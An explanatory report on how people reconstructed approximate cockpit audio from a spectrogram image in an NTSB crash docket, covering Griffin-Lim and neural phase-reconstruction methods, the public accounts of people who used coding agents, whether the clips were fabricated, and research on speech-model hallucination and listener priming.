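To recover the original pitch, software has to give every frame phases that agree with those of the neighbouring frames. For example, if frames start 10 milliseconds apart, a steady tone at 1,025 Hz goes through 10.25 cycles from one start to the next. Whole cycles don't change the phase, so the tone's phase at the start of each frame must be a quarter of a cycle, or 90 degrees, ahead of its phase at the start of the previous one.

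Suppose the software ignores this and gives every frame a phase of zero. For a tone at 1,050 Hz, the frames are 10.5 cycles apart. Each frame's wave is therefore half a cycle out of step with the next, and the two cancel wherever they overlap with equal strength. Microsoft warns of this cancellation in the notes for its spectrogram inversion toolbox.

The magnitudes help somewhat in finding the right phases. A tone at 1,025 Hz shows up most strongly in the channels at 1,000 and 1,031.25 Hz, and their relative strength shows where the tone lies between them. The frequency estimate has to be accurate, because at this frame spacing each 1 Hz of error adds 3.6 degrees of phase error per frame. Speech is harder than a steady tone because the pitch of a voice keeps changing, and its harmonics change with it.

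### The Griffin-Lim algorithm

Daniel Griffin and Jae Lim published their method in 1984. It starts with guessed phases and corrects them in a loop:

1. Combine the picture's magnitudes with the current phases.
2. Turn the result into sound, averaging the frames where they overlap.
3. Calculate the STFT of that sound.
4. Keep the new phases, discard the new magnitudes, and return to step 1.

The averaging in step 2 improves the phases. If two overlapping frames give different values for the same samples, the average lies between them, and the phases calculated from it are more consistent than before. Windowing also helps. Aalto University's *The Griffin-Lim algorithm* explains that windowing makes each sound leak into neighbouring frequencies, so neighbouring channels also share information about phase.

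Peer, Welker and Gerkmann (2022), in *Beyond Griffin-Lim*, write the loop as two projections. A projection replaces something with the nearest thing that satisfies a condition. If A stands for the magnitudes in the picture and X for the current estimate, with both magnitude and phase, the two projections are:

P_A(X) = A · X / |X|

P_C(X) = STFT(inverse STFT(X))

Each round of the algorithm computes P_C(P_A(X)). P_A keeps the phases of X and replaces its magnitudes with those from the picture. P_C then replaces the result with the nearest set of values that an actual sound could produce. If X ever has the picture's magnitudes and is also a set of values that an actual sound could produce, that sound fits the picture exactly and further rounds change nothing.

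Griffin and Lim proved that the mismatch between the picture and the sound's own spectrogram never grows from one round to the next, because each projection moves to the nearest point that meets its condition. But the mismatch can stop shrinking long before it reaches zero.

The table follows the algorithm from two starting guesses, using the signal 3, 1, 2, 5 from the previous section. Each frame has two samples, so its components are their sum and their difference, and the phase of each component is just a plus or minus sign. The correct signs are plus for every sum and for the first difference, and minus for the other two differences. The error is the total of the squared differences between the computed signal's magnitudes and the correct ones.

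| Round | Start with every sign plus | Error | Start with only the last difference minus | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3, 1.5, 3, 2 | 11 | 3, 1.5, 1.5, 5 | 2 |
| 2 | 3, 1, 3.5, 2 | 9 | 3, 1.25, 1.75, 5 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 3, 1, 3.5, 2 | 9 | 3, 1, 2, 5 | 0 |

The first guess, with every sign positive, gives the frames (3, 1), (2, 1) and (5, 2). The first two frames give different values for the second sample, so the algorithm averages 1 and 2 to get 1.5. It averages 1 and 5 in the same way to get 3 for the third sample. In the next round it corrects the sign of the middle difference, but the last difference stays positive, and after that nothing changes. The second guess has one wrong sign but reaches the exact answer in three rounds.

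The algorithm gets stuck because two estimates can both meet the first condition, having the right magnitudes, while the estimate halfway between them does not. If their phases are opposite, for example, the halfway estimate has a magnitude of zero. To get from a poor solution to the right one, the algorithm might first have to increase the mismatch, which it never does.

Longer frames with more overlap leave fewer such traps but do not eliminate them. In an example from Aalto University's textbook, the algorithm recovers one pure tone fairly well but fails on a lower one. This failure has little bearing on speech, because each frame held only about two-thirds of a cycle of the lower tone. In a 32-millisecond frame, that would be a tone of about 21 Hz, well below any voice. The textbook also gives a speech example that uses 30-millisecond windows and 32 rounds. According to the textbook,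 the overall quality is good, but a listener can easily hear the distortion.

The typical faults are an added echo and a hollow quality that engineers call phasiness. Takamichi, Saito and colleagues (2018), in *Phase Reconstruction from Amplitude Spectrograms Based on von-Mises-Distribution Deep Neural Network*, attribute both to poor starting phases. If the phases of overlapping frames do not quite match, the frames place the same sound at slightly different times. The copies spread the sound out like a short echo, and they partly cancel at some frequencies, which makes the voice sound hollow. In vowels, the harmonics line up to make a sharp pulse each time the vocal folds snap shut. If the phases of the harmonics are wrong relative to one another, the pulse also smears out over the whole cycle.

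### Better starting points and better loops

The result depends heavily on the first guess, so one way to improve it is to start with a better one. Slaney built the waveform from left to right, sliding each new frame along the existing sound until the two matched best. For a steady tone, the waveform was as good before any correction as one that started from zero phases and went through five rounds. Single-pass spectrogram inversion instead finds the strongest frequencies in each frame and advances their phases with the arithmetic used above for the 1,025 Hz tone. Wolfram's function uses this method by default to choose the starting phases for Griffin-Lim, and the script on Hugging Face follows it with 50 rounds of Griffin-Lim.

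Other engineers have changed the loop itself. Griffin and Lim took their idea from an older algorithm in optics, where researchers reconstruct images from light whose phase their detectors cannot record. Newer methods from optics also help with speech. Peer and colleagues tested several of these methods on 100 recorded sentences, with 32-millisecond frames starting every 8 milliseconds. They discarded the phases, started from random ones and compared the results with the original recordings.

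The simplest change, fast Griffin-Lim, moves the estimate almost as far again in the same direction after each round, before starting the next. This reaches a good answer sooner, and usually a better one. The methods from optics deliberately go past the nearest point that meets a condition, which lets them leave a poor solution that would trap Griffin-Lim.

After 400 rounds, every method except the original Griffin-Lim gave very good speech, and the Difference Map, one of the methods from optics, did best. Peer and colleagues got still better results by combining two methods. With 100 rounds in all, speech quality scored highest when they ran the Difference Map for 60 rounds, to get near a good solution, and then fast Griffin-Lim for 40. All of the methods did worse when the frames overlapped less, so a better algorithm only partly makes up for a narrow picture.

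None of this takes a powerful computer. In 2018 Oyamada, Kameoka and colleagues ran 400 rounds of Griffin-Lim on an ordinary processor in about the time it takes to play the recording (*Generative Adversarial Network-Based Approach to Signal Reconstruction from Magnitude Spectrograms*). At their settings, a 30-second clip would take about half a minute. More closely spaced frames would take longer, but still only minutes.

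### Networks that estimate phase

Griffin-Lim looks only for phases that make overlapping frames consistent, and uses no knowledge of what speech or any other sound is like. A neural network can instead learn from recordings which phases usually accompany a given pattern of magnitudes. Training examples are easy to make, because both the magnitudes and the correct phases can be computed from any recording.

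Takamichi and colleagues trained a network on about six hours of speech by one woman and then refined its estimates with 100 rounds of Griffin-Lim. In their best tests, listeners preferred the result to ordinary Griffin-Lim in about three-quarters of 300 comparisons. The test recordings were of the same woman, which made the task easier than it would be with another speaker.

Their experiment also showed that estimating phases only up to 2 kHz brought little or no benefit. Estimating them up to 4 kHz brought nearly all the improvement, and listeners heard no further gain from going up to 8 kHz. This is probably because most high-frequency energy comes from hissing sounds such as "s", whose phases are close to random.

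Oyamada and colleagues trained a network on speech from 28 speakers and tested it on two others. They trained a second network to distinguish the first one's output from real speech, and adjusted the first to make its output harder to distinguish. Five listeners preferred the results to those from 400 rounds of Griffin-Lim in 76 per cent of 50 comparisons. The test was small, and the frames overlapped by only half, which put Griffin-Lim at a disadvantage.

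In *Deep Griffin-Lim Iteration* (2019), Masuyama, Yatabe and colleagues put a network inside the Griffin-Lim loop. After each round, it estimates the remaining error and subtracts it. Ten rounds took about as long as 100 rounds of ordinary Griffin-Lim and scored better on automatic measures of quality and intelligibility. At the end, the program restores the spectrogram's magnitudes, so the network can influence only the phases, which is useful when the goal is to find out what a picture contains.

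### Neural vocoders and diffusion

A neural vocoder is a trained network that turns a spectrogram directly into a waveform. Much of the detail in the sound is missing from the spectrogram, so the vocoder fills it in using what it has learned about speech. Engineers developed vocoders mainly for computer voices, where one program produces a coarse spectrogram from text and the vocoder turns it into sound.

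Some vocoders use diffusion, the technique behind many image generators. WaveGrad, for example, starts with random noise and removes some of it at each step, guided by a mel spectrogram, until speech remains. It can go wrong when the spectrogram or the voice differs from its training data. *GLA-Grad++* (Baoueb, Bie and colleagues, 2025) describes a method meant to keep the output closer to the spectrogram. It first runs fast Griffin-Lim to get a rough version of the sound. In the early steps, it uses this rough version in place of WaveGrad's usual estimate of the clean speech. In the later steps, it goes back to using WaveGrad's own estimates.

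Baoueb and colleagues tested the method on recordings of a single reader and of 10 speakers whose voices were not in the network's training data. They scored the results with PESQ, an automatic estimate of how good speech would sound to listeners, with a maximum of about 4.5, and STOI, an estimate of intelligibility from 0 to 1. GLA-Grad, in the table, is an earlier version that ran Griffin-Lim repeatedly during the early steps.

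| Method | PESQ, one reader | STOI, one reader | PESQ, new speakers | STOI, new speakers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WaveGrad alone | 3.60 | 0.970 | 3.45 | 0.907 |
| GLA-Grad | 3.46 | 0.963 | 2.02 | 0.858 |
| GLA-Grad++, three of six steps guided | 3.81 | 0.974 | 3.77 | 0.917 |
| GLA-Grad++, four of six steps guided | 3.89 | 0.982 | 3.83 | 0.923 |
| Griffin-Lim alone | 3.78 | 0.986 | 3.82 | 0.971 |

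GLA-Grad++ clearly improves on WaveGrad but hardly at all on Griffin-Lim. For new speakers, its best version and Griffin-Lim score almost the same on quality, and Griffin-Lim scores higher on intelligibility. The test recordings were clean and had plenty of overlap between frames, which suits Griffin-Lim. Automatic scores may also miss some of the echo and hollowness that put listeners off in the other studies. Still, anyone with a detailed spectrogram of speech could recover the words without a neural vocoder.

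Baoueb and colleagues also measured how much the phases affect quality. When they gave the rough version the true phases of the original recording, the quality score for the single reader rose to 4.04. When they instead gave it the true magnitudes and used Griffin-Lim to estimate the phases, the score rose only to 3.89.

PESQ and STOI compare a result with the original recording, so someone who has only a picture cannot calculate them. They can instead make a spectrogram of the reconstructed sound and compare it with the picture, as Peer and colleagues did in one of their measures. A close match shows that the software followed the picture well, but not that the picture was accurate or that the person chose the right settings.

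Learned methods offer the most when the picture is poor, because they can fill even very large gaps using their training data. Tamiti, Joshi and colleagues (2025), in *WaLi*, trained a network to produce speech with frequencies up to 4 kHz from ventilation sensors that took as few as 500 readings a second, though the sound quality was poor. The sensor data did not contain the missing frequencies in any usable form, so the network had to infer them from what usually accompanies the available frequencies in other recordings.

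If engine noise covers a consonant in a cockpit spectrogram, Griffin-Lim reproduces the noise, and the listener hears that something is missing. A vocoder trained on clean speech changes the magnitudes as well as the phases, so it may replace the noise with a clear consonant that fits the sounds around it, whether or not the speaker said it.

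## What the public accounts say about the people and tools

Two people have told a reporter what they did with the NTSB's picture: Manley, who suggested on X that it might contain recoverable audio, and John McElhone, who runs a small company that makes electrical turbines. McElhone turned the picture into sound but did not post the result. Engadget's *People used AI to recreate the voices of pilots killed* relays an account from the technology site Ars Technica of an unnamed X user who worked with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The press coverage includes no first-hand account from anyone known to have posted a clip, so the method behind the audio that most listeners heard must largely be inferred.

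A first-hand account comes from someone who did or saw what it describes, while a reported account comes through someone else. The time of the NTSB's response comes from its statement on X (NTSB, 2026).

| Date in 2026 | Event | Source | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19 May | The NTSB published the PDF | Claburn | Reported |
| 20 May | Manley suggested that people could recover audio from the picture | Manley's post, quoted by Claburn | First-hand |
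| Not given | McElhone made audio in about ten minutes and did not post it | Interview with McElhone, Michigan Public | First-hand |
| Not given | An X user made audio in ten minutes with Codex | Engadget, citing Ars Technica | Reported |
| By 21 May, 19:07 UTC | Several people had made approximate audio | NTSB | Reported |
| By 23 May | Clips were on Reddit as well as X | Homendy's appeal to both sites, quoted by Claburn | Inferred |
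| 23 May | Clips were still available on X | Claburn | First-hand |

### From Manley's post to the clips

Manley predicted in his post that "you can probably reconstruct a lot of audio" from the image, but he does not seem to have recovered any himself by then. *AI Was Used to Recreate the Voices of Dead Pilots* (Geryani, 2026) reproduces the post with a picture attached. If that picture was the spectrogram, everyone who read his suggestion also saw the image to try it on. The PDF would still have been the better source, because X usually compresses uploaded pictures.

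The post came at most 43 hours before the NTSB's statement, so it is a likely trigger for the reconstructions, but the timing does not prove it. Michigan Public reported that some of Manley's followers took the post as a challenge, and its story discusses McElhone immediately afterwards. Jalopnik reported that Manley had since deleted the post, and left open whether it had inspired anyone or people had thought of the idea independently. Thousands of people may have opened the docket that week, and some of them would have known that software can invert a spectrogram.

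MiGFlug's *Spectrogram Leak Cracks Open the Black Box* (2026) dates the clips even earlier. It reports that strangers had turned the image into sound within minutes of its release on 19 May, and that the audio was on X and Reddit by the next morning. That would put the clips at about the same time as Manley's post, or before it. No other account dates them so early, and the timing fits badly with Manley's post, which he wrote as though nobody had yet turned the image into sound.

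About two hours after the NTSB announced that it had taken its dockets offline, Manley replied on X to thank the agency for looking into the problem. He also made a video explaining why investigators had drawn the spectrograms and how the audio was recovered from them. By the end of the month, he had told Michigan Public that the NTSB should not have published the images, but that his own mistake was "to idly speculate in public on something that could have serious legal consequences". He said that with more thought he would have worked on it further himself or simply told the NTSB.

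### Ten minutes with a coding agent

McElhone has given the most informative public account of the method. He told Michigan Public that he had no knowledge of audio but worked out how to do it in about ten minutes. He often uses AI tools to write computer code for his business. He said that "the AI is just using tools that already exist" and that somebody could have written the same code by hand, though it would have taken much longer.

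The tool described in the public accounts is a coding agent, an AI system that writes and runs software. The user explains the task in ordinary language, and the agent writes a program, runs it, reads the output or error messages, and revises the program until it works. For this task, the program had to measure the spectrogram image and then estimate the phases, perhaps with the Griffin-Lim algorithm.

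Ten minutes is believable. Griffin-Lim takes about half a minute to process a 30-second clip at the settings Oyamada and colleagues used, so an agent would have most of the ten minutes to write the program and correct its settings. People without a background in audio used to get stuck on those steps, and even Ho, who already used an audio library, had to ask for help.

McElhone gave the ten-minute figure from memory, however, and did not say whether it included finding the PDF or making a second attempt. There is also no public information about the quality of his audio, which may have been clear sentences or a noisy murmur with a few recognizable words. McElhone was used to directing AI tools, so his experience shows that a person could manage without knowledge of audio, but it is weaker evidence about someone who had never used a coding agent. Reporters also had little reason to look for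 people who tried the same thing and gave up.

Engadget's only sentence on the Codex reconstruction says that an X user reported doing it in ten minutes. McElhone could be that user. The time is the same, both used AI, and if McElhone was one of Manley's followers, he may well have an X account. But Michigan Public does not name the AI tool McElhone used or give an account name for him, and Engadget does not name the X user. Ten minutes is also a round figure that two people could easily give independently.

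These reports don't establish whether McElhone and the Codex user are the same person. McElhone chose not to post his audio, but he could still have written about the result on X. The ten-minute figure is more credible if they are different people, because then two people independently found the job quick. Otherwise, both reports repeat one person's estimate.

### The makers of the clips

The ten-minute figure comes from one or two people and does not describe the clips that spread. McElhone kept his audio private, and Engadget does not mention whether the Codex user posted any. MiGFlug still opens its account by claiming that the job took "the internet roughly ten minutes", although the people who posted clips may have spent ten minutes or a whole night on them.

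The coverage does not identify the people who posted the audio, and no published code or interview documents how they made it. In the comments under Slashdot's *NTSB Wants PDF Removed After It Exposed Final Cockpit Audio*, a reader asked which tool they had used and got no answer. Another asserted that people had "vibe coded" the old algorithm, meaning they had an AI write the program from a loose description. This is probably a good guess, given McElhone's account, but the commenter offered no evidence that the posted clips were made this way.

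The best evidence about their method is in the audio. The clip Skores described had background noise and echoes, and it included the NTSB's test recordings. Software that inverts a spectrogram converts everything in the image, including any test sounds. Someone producing speech from the transcript would have had no reason to add test sounds from a different MD-11. The echoes also fit spectrogram inversion, since poorly estimated phases typically cause them, though a small, hard-walled cockpit also produces echoes.

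Whoever made that clip almost certainly started from the NTSB's picture. The clip's contents do not show whether the maker used plain Griffin-Lim, a newer algorithm or a neural vocoder, or whether a person or an AI wrote the program. They are also not evidence about other clips, which different people may have made in different ways.

### Whether anyone used the transcript

Several outlets reported that people had combined the spectrogram with the written transcript of the cockpit recording, which was in the same docket. TechCrunch attributed this to the NTSB, while Geryani gave no source. A photo caption in the aviation magazine FLYING said that, according to the NTSB, people had used AI to "animate the crash transcripts", and the headline called the recordings fabricated. The text of the article, Godlewski's *NTSB*, mentions only sound spectrum imagery as the raw material.

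The NTSB's statements do not support the claim that people used its transcript. The agency wrote on X and on its website that people had reconstructed approximate audio "from sound spectrum imagery", and it did not mention a transcript. Homendy wrote of audio extracted from "visualized data", and a spokesperson told CNN that nobody had known "you can recreate audio from a picture". Another spokesperson, Peter Knudson, also referred only to sound-spectrum imagery in a statement to Michigan Public at the end of May, after the agency had had more than a week to look into what happened. If the NTSB had known that people had used its transcript, it would have had good reason to say so in at least one of these statements, since it routinely publishes transcripts and would need to decide whether to continue.

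The mistake may have come from a different recreation of the crash. Claburn reports that someone also reconstructed the accident with a flight simulator and the transcript. A reader who saw both could easily have confused them, but nobody has confirmed this explanation.

A transcript would also have been of no use to the Griffin-Lim algorithm, which takes magnitudes, not words, as input. A person could have used it to add subtitles, or to check whether the software's settings had produced anything like the right sentences. Someone could also have given it to a speech-generating model along with the picture. That would have been much more serious, because the model could then have produced words that the picture did not contain. The makers are unidentified, so nobody can rule this out for every clip. But the attribution to the NTSB is unsupported, and no other account gives direct evidence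 that anyone used the transcript to make the audio.

### Whether anyone used voice cloning

The evidence for voice cloning is even weaker. Voice cloning uses samples of a person's voice to generate new speech that imitates that person. A post by Lihh27, in *NTSB suspends public accident database access*, attributes the clips to "AI voice-cloning tools", but neither the NTSB nor McElhone described anything like this. To clone the crew's voices, someone would have needed other recordings of them and, usually, a text for the cloned voices to read. The claim therefore tends to depend on the transcript claim, which also lacks good support.

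The developer Sergii Muliarchuk names a different technology, "AI vocoders", in *Can AI Reconstruct Audio From Spectrograms Alone?*. This is more plausible, because neural vocoders turn spectrograms into sound and anyone can download one. Most vocoders expect a mel spectrogram with particular settings, so the picture's measurements would first have to be converted to match, which a coding agent could do. But nobody who made a clip has said they used a vocoder, and there is no sign of one in the other accounts.

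The existing tools McElhone mentioned could include a downloaded vocoder or a program that uses a trained network to remove background noise from speech. Either could add detail that was not in the spectrogram image. Griffin-Lim is the most likely method for a quick attempt, because audio libraries include it and it needs no trained model, but McElhone did not name the algorithm in his interview.

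The NTSB's critics and defenders have sometimes used "AI" for all of these things. In its first headline, preserved by the news aggregator PulseAugur, Ars Technica said "AI users" were re-creating dead pilots' voices, and it later changed the phrase to "Internet users". The OECD's *AI Reconstructs and Leaks Protected Cockpit Audio from UPS Crash* (2026), an entry in a public database of AI incidents, lists the AI's task as content generation. The entry's AI-written text, which does not represent the OECD's official view, bases the classification on an "AI system or AI-related technology" having reconstructed the audio through image recognition and signal processing. That description is so broad that it might also cover Griffin and Lim's 1984 program.

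Whether a human programmer could have done the AI's part without changing the sound depends on what the AI did. If a coding agent writes a Griffin-Lim program, a person who writes the same program with the same settings will get the same sound, apart from small differences due to random starting phases. The agent affects how quickly the audio appears and who can make it. If a speech-generating model produces the sound, its training affects what the listener hears, and a program without the model would give a different result. All the direct evidence in this case is of AI used to write a program, although the word "recreate" in many headlines suggests that a model generated the sound.

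### Old mathematics and a new tool

Homendy called it "deeply troubling" that people could use "emerging technology" to extract cockpit audio from the NTSB's graphs. Claburn replied that "emerging" here meant at least 42 years old, and cited Griffin and Lim's paper. Jalopnik made the same objection. Slashdot readers found even older examples, including the Pattern Playback of the late 1940s.

Claburn is right about the mathematics. Software for inverting spectrograms had also been available for many years. In 2014 the engineer Malcolm Slaney announced a free package in *Spectrogram Inversion Toolbox*, and Microsoft offered it for download. The textbook from Aalto University implements the main loop of Griffin-Lim in a few lines of Python. The NTSB has a laboratory that specialises in the sound spectra of cockpit recordings, so it is surprising that everyone who reviewed the PDF seems to have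 missed the risk. The spokesperson's remark that "nobody was aware" can be true only of the people at the agency.

But the 1984 method starts from a table of magnitudes and a known window, and does not cover how to extract that table from a coloured figure in a PDF, with unknown settings and perhaps gridlines. An audio engineer could have worked this out in 1984 with a scanner and a lot of patience, and in 2020 probably in an afternoon. McElhone, who knew nothing about audio, did it in ten minutes. This is the valid part of Homendy's complaint, and Claburn concedes it in the same article, writing that machine learning models had "undoubtedly lowered the technical barriers".

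The NTSB's first statement attributed the change to "advances in image recognition and computational methods". This is puzzling because matching a pixel's colour to a scale is simple arithmetic, while image recognition usually means identifying what a picture shows. The agency did not explain the phrase, but it makes more sense if it referred to coding agents, many of which can read the axis labels on a figure so that the user doesn't have to type them in. By the end of May, Knudson was naming artificial intelligence, though only as something that "may allow" people to reconstruct approximate audio.

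Both sides understated how hard it is to tell how much of the change was due to AI. The NTSB had published this kind of material for years, apparently without anyone posting audio made from it. Coding agents are one possible reason it happened in 2026. Another is that Manley told his large audience, which has the right interests, that audio could probably be recovered from the picture. The crash was also widely reported, and the picture may have been more detailed than most. A problem is much easier to start on when people know it probably has a solution. McElhone seems to have had both an AI tool and Manley's hint, so his success doesn't show which mattered more. A better test would be whether anyone had privately recovered speech from the older graphs in the NTSB's dockets before coding agents existed.

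## Reconstruction, re-enactment and fabrication

Officials and reporters described the clips differently. The NTSB wrote of "approximations", Engadget of recreated voices, and Homendy of "manipulated posts", while the aviation magazine FLYING described recordings "fabricated with AI" in a headline. Unlike a fabrication, an approximation of a recording can be evidence of what happened in the cockpit. A listener has to know where each feature of the sound came from to judge which description fits.

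### Four ways to make the audio

Spectrogram inversion computes a sound whose spectrogram matches a given image. The algorithm supplies only the missing phases. Everything else in the sound comes from what the image preserved of the recording.

Inversion improved by a speech model starts from the same spectrogram image, but a trained network, such as a neural vocoder or a program that removes noise from speech, also changes the magnitudes. The result follows the recording where the image shows the speech clearly, but where noise hides the speech, the network fills the gap with whatever its training makes most likely.

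Speech generated in a cloned voice contains no sound from the cockpit voice recorder. Its words come from the NTSB's transcript, and the general character of the voice comes from other recordings of the same person.

In a re-enactment from the transcript alone, an actor or a stock synthetic voice reads the words. Using a voice cloned from samples of the crew's speech is still only a re-enactment, but listeners may mistake it for the real person.

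| Feature | Inversion | Inversion with a speech model | Cloned voice | Re-enactment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Words | Recording | Recording where clear, model elsewhere | Transcript, with possible model errors | Transcript |
| Timing | Recording | Recording | Transcript for the start of each remark, model within it | Transcript for the start of each remark, performer within it |
| Pitch | Recording | Recording where clear, model elsewhere | Model | Performer |
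| Loudness | Recording | Recording, altered by the model | Model | Performer |
| Background sound | Recording | Recording, often reduced | None, unless someone adds it | None, unless someone adds it |

Suppose a speaker on a recording says "nine" while the pitch of their voice rises from 110 to 140 Hz, and fan noise hides the consonants. Inverting the spectrogram would reproduce the vowel, the rising pitch and the fan noise, but a listener could not tell whether the word was "nine" or "five". A speech model might produce a clean "five" with the same rising pitch. A cloned voice or an actor would say "nine" if that is the word in the transcript, but the pitch might fall. Audio that contains none of the recorded sound can therefore have more accurate words than audio computed from the recording.

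That accuracy depends on the transcript, which is a product of human judgement. *Group Chairman's Factual Report* (Cushman, 2005), an NTSB document on the crash of Pinnacle Airlines Flight 3701, comes with a warning that transcribing a cockpit recording is "not a precise science" and that parts of a transcript can mislead when read out of context. Speech generators also sometimes depart from the text they are given. *Mitigating Hallucinations in LM-Based TTS Models via Distribution Alignment Using GFlowNets* (2025) describes a manual check of such errors, which found mispronounced, skipped or repeated words, misplaced pauses, and meaningful speech that did not match the text.

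Whether a clip is a fabrication depends on both how it was made and what people claim about it. An actor's reading of a transcript is honest if it is labeled as a reading, but it becomes a fabrication if someone posts it as leaked cockpit audio. Someone using a speech model can also spread invented words without knowing it.

### Whether the clips were fabricated

The NTSB's comparison recordings remain the best evidence that the clip in CNN's report, which Seattle Medium also published, came from the published spectrogram. The clip's background noise and echoes are weaker evidence, because someone passing off a cloned voice as a reconstruction would have a reason to add both and could do so with ordinary editing software. The noise is slight evidence against the use of a speech model, since many such models remove it.

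Comparing the clip with the published spectrogram would be a stronger test. In a clip made by inverting the spectrogram, the harmonics of the voices should match the lines in the image. If the spectrogram shows the bell that rang until the recording ended, each stroke should also match in time and frequency. Someone could dub a bell onto a cloned voice at roughly the right moment, but could hardly match every harmonic without using the spectrogram. The test would not reliably distinguish plain inversion from inversion with a speech model, because a good vocoder also follows the spectrogram closely.

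Nothing on record supports FLYING's description of that clip as "fabricated". The text of Godlewski's article describes inverting the spectrogram, and only the headline and the photo caption about animated transcripts suggest that the speech was generated from text.

*AI Has Found a New Way Into Aviation Crash Investigations* (Smits, 2026), an article on the aviation site AeroXplorer, describes the clips inconsistently, first as "not fabricated from scratch" and later as "fabricated audio". Smits also writes that they spread in the days after the crash, six months before the spectrogram was published, and treats the NTSB's preliminary report as still to come. Given these problems, the article is weak evidence for its claim that the NTSB told the public to disregard the clips.

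"Manipulated" is harder to assess. Homendy may have meant only that people had processed the audio, since the same post, which Claburn quotes, mentions extracting it from the NTSB's graphs. If Homendy meant that they had changed the crew's words, nobody has published evidence of that.

The maker of the flight-simulator version based it on the transcript, so any spoken dialogue in it is re-enactment. The version would be a fabrication only if someone presented it as the recording.

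### Speech models that invent sounds

Anyone who found an inverted clip too noisy could have run it through a free program that cleans up speech. Rong, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *PASE*, measured how such programs affect the words. They distinguish linguistic hallucination, which changes what the speaker says, from acoustic hallucination, which changes what the speaker sounds like.

Rong and colleagues made 1,000 test samples by mixing read speech with noise and adding room echo to about half of them. The speech ranged from 15 decibels stronger than the noise to 5 decibels weaker. After each program processed the samples, a speech recogniser transcribed the results, and the researchers counted the wrong, missing and extra words per 100 words spoken. Other software estimated how good the speech sounded, on a scale up to 5, and how closely the voice matched the original speaker's, with 1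 for a perfect match.

| Audio | Word errors | Sound quality | Match to speaker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean original | 2.60% | 3.26 | 1.00 |
| Noisy, unprocessed | 14.35% | 1.44 | 0.77 |
| TF-GridNet (not generative) | 9.93% | 2.62 | 0.80 |
| Adobe Enhance Speech V2 | 21.32% | 4.09 | 0.60 |
| FlowSE | 30.13% | 1.74 | 0.57 |
| LLaSE-G1 | 36.58% | 3.17 | 0.42 |
| StoRM | 45.94% | 2.55 | 0.63 |
| PASE | 7.49% | 3.09 | 0.80 |

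Adobe's commercial program scored highest for sound quality, above even the clean originals, but its output had about 50% more word errors than the noisy samples it started from. PASE, which Rong and colleagues designed to avoid this problem, roughly halved the errors, so generative models do not always make the words less accurate. The recogniser caused some of the errors in every row, since it made a few even on clean speech.

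*Are These Even Words?* (2025) reports that generative speech models are especially likely to hallucinate when the input is severely degraded or ambiguous. Automatic quality scores that do not compare the output with the original speech generally miss the problem because the invented speech sounds natural. Counting the speech sounds that differ from a known text does reveal it.

In *AP-GRPO* (2026), a study of software that reconstructs impaired speech, for example, the baseline model turned the single word "bat" into "bat bay a at". On one set of recordings, errors in meaningful words fell from 77.9 to 26.1 per 100 words spoken after training that rewarded the model for matching the sounds in the speech.

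These models do badly on inputs like this spectrogram, which was measured from a PDF and mixes voices, engines and an alarm. A noisy clip with gaps is therefore better evidence of the crew's words than a clean one, unless whoever made the clean clip can show how they did it.

### Hearing words after reading them

Listeners can also supply missing words themselves. Many people could have read the crew's words in the docket before they played a clip.

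In *Top-Down Influences of Written Text on Perceived Clarity of Degraded Speech* (2013), Sohoglu, Peelle and colleagues tested how reading affects hearing, using 19 listeners and 360 one-syllable words. They replaced the fine detail of each word with noise, keeping only the rise and fall of loudness in 1 to 16 frequency bands. In a pilot test with no text, listeners identified 17 per cent of the words with four bands and 68 per cent with eight.

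In the main experiment, listeners heard a spoken word and saw the same word, a different word or a row of x's on a screen. The text appeared 0.8 seconds before or after the spoken word began. Listeners rated the clarity of the speech from 1 to 8. Matching text raised the ratings and mismatching text lowered them, and the effect was larger when the text came first. Matching text helped most when the speech had a moderate amount of detail, but it also raised ratings for one-band speech, which nobody can understand without help.

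In a second experiment, with 14 listeners, the effect weakened once the text came more than about an eighth of a second after the word began. Subtitles timed to the speech would therefore work nearly as well as reading the transcript beforehand. *Expectations boost the reconstruction of auditory features from electrophysiological responses* reports a similar result for whole sentences. Distorted speech suddenly became clear to its 21 adult listeners after they read the matching sentence, but not after they read a different one.

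Wrong text can be persuasive too, if it roughly fits the sound. In *'Assisting' listeners to hear words that aren't there*, Fraser (2018) played 76 people a minute of very poor covert audio from a murder trial and asked them to write down what they heard. One of them wrote "Adelaide bank account", a phrase Fraser had made up to fit some of the syllables. Fraser then asked 37 of the listeners to find the phrase in the recording. All of them located it; 25 said they definitely heard it, and 12 said they thought they did.

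The other 39 listeners looked for a phrase from the police transcript. The phrase had helped to convict the defendant, but earlier research had shown it to be wrong. Nobody had written it down unprompted, but 11 now heard it, or thought they did, where the police had put it. The made-up phrase was more convincing because it fitted the sound better.

In *Research Report*, Clements describes an experiment in which 182 participants listened to audio that a documentary had "enhanced". The audio contained almost no identifiable speech sounds. Only 10 people reported any words on first hearing, and no two of them wrote the same thing. When Clements suggested the documentary's four phrases, three of them were each heard by 58 to 70 per cent of listeners. Playing the same audio again made people more likely to accept the suggested phrases, and people trained in linguistics were no less likely to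 accept them than others.

Correcting a false suggestion afterwards only partly undoes its effect. Fraser (2011), in *Interpretation of a Crisis Call*, played 190 people a disputed emergency call. About 30 per cent of those given an incriminating suggestion heard it in the call, and about half of these still heard it after learning that experts had rejected it. Fraser and Kinoshita (2021), in *Injustice Arising from the Unnoticed Power of Priming*, conclude that a listener's confidence is a poor guide to accuracy.

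Unlike the forensic recordings, the clips from Flight 2976 have a transcript that is probably right. A group of specialists made it for the NTSB from a recording that the agency described as "good quality", according to AVweb. People who had read the transcript therefore probably heard the correct words in the clips. But their success is weak evidence of how many words someone who had not read it would understand, which is the measure of how much speech the spectrogram disclosed.

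### Whether the crew sounded calm

Manley told Michigan Public that the pilots "sounded a lot calmer" in the audio than in the transcript, which made them seem more professional. Manley was treating the clip as evidence of the crew's tone of voice, and their tone as evidence of their state of mind.

The argument works only if the clip was reconstructed from the spectrogram, because the tone of a cloned voice would come from the voice model. The clip CNN described almost certainly was reconstructed that way, but Manley did not identify the clip he heard.

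Listeners can judge a speaker's calmness from the reconstruction only if it also preserves the cues they rely on, which include pace, pitch, loudness and steadiness of voice. Inversion should preserve pace and pauses well, and pitch too if the spectrogram image is detailed enough. A slight tremor or breathiness is less likely to survive the errors in phase.

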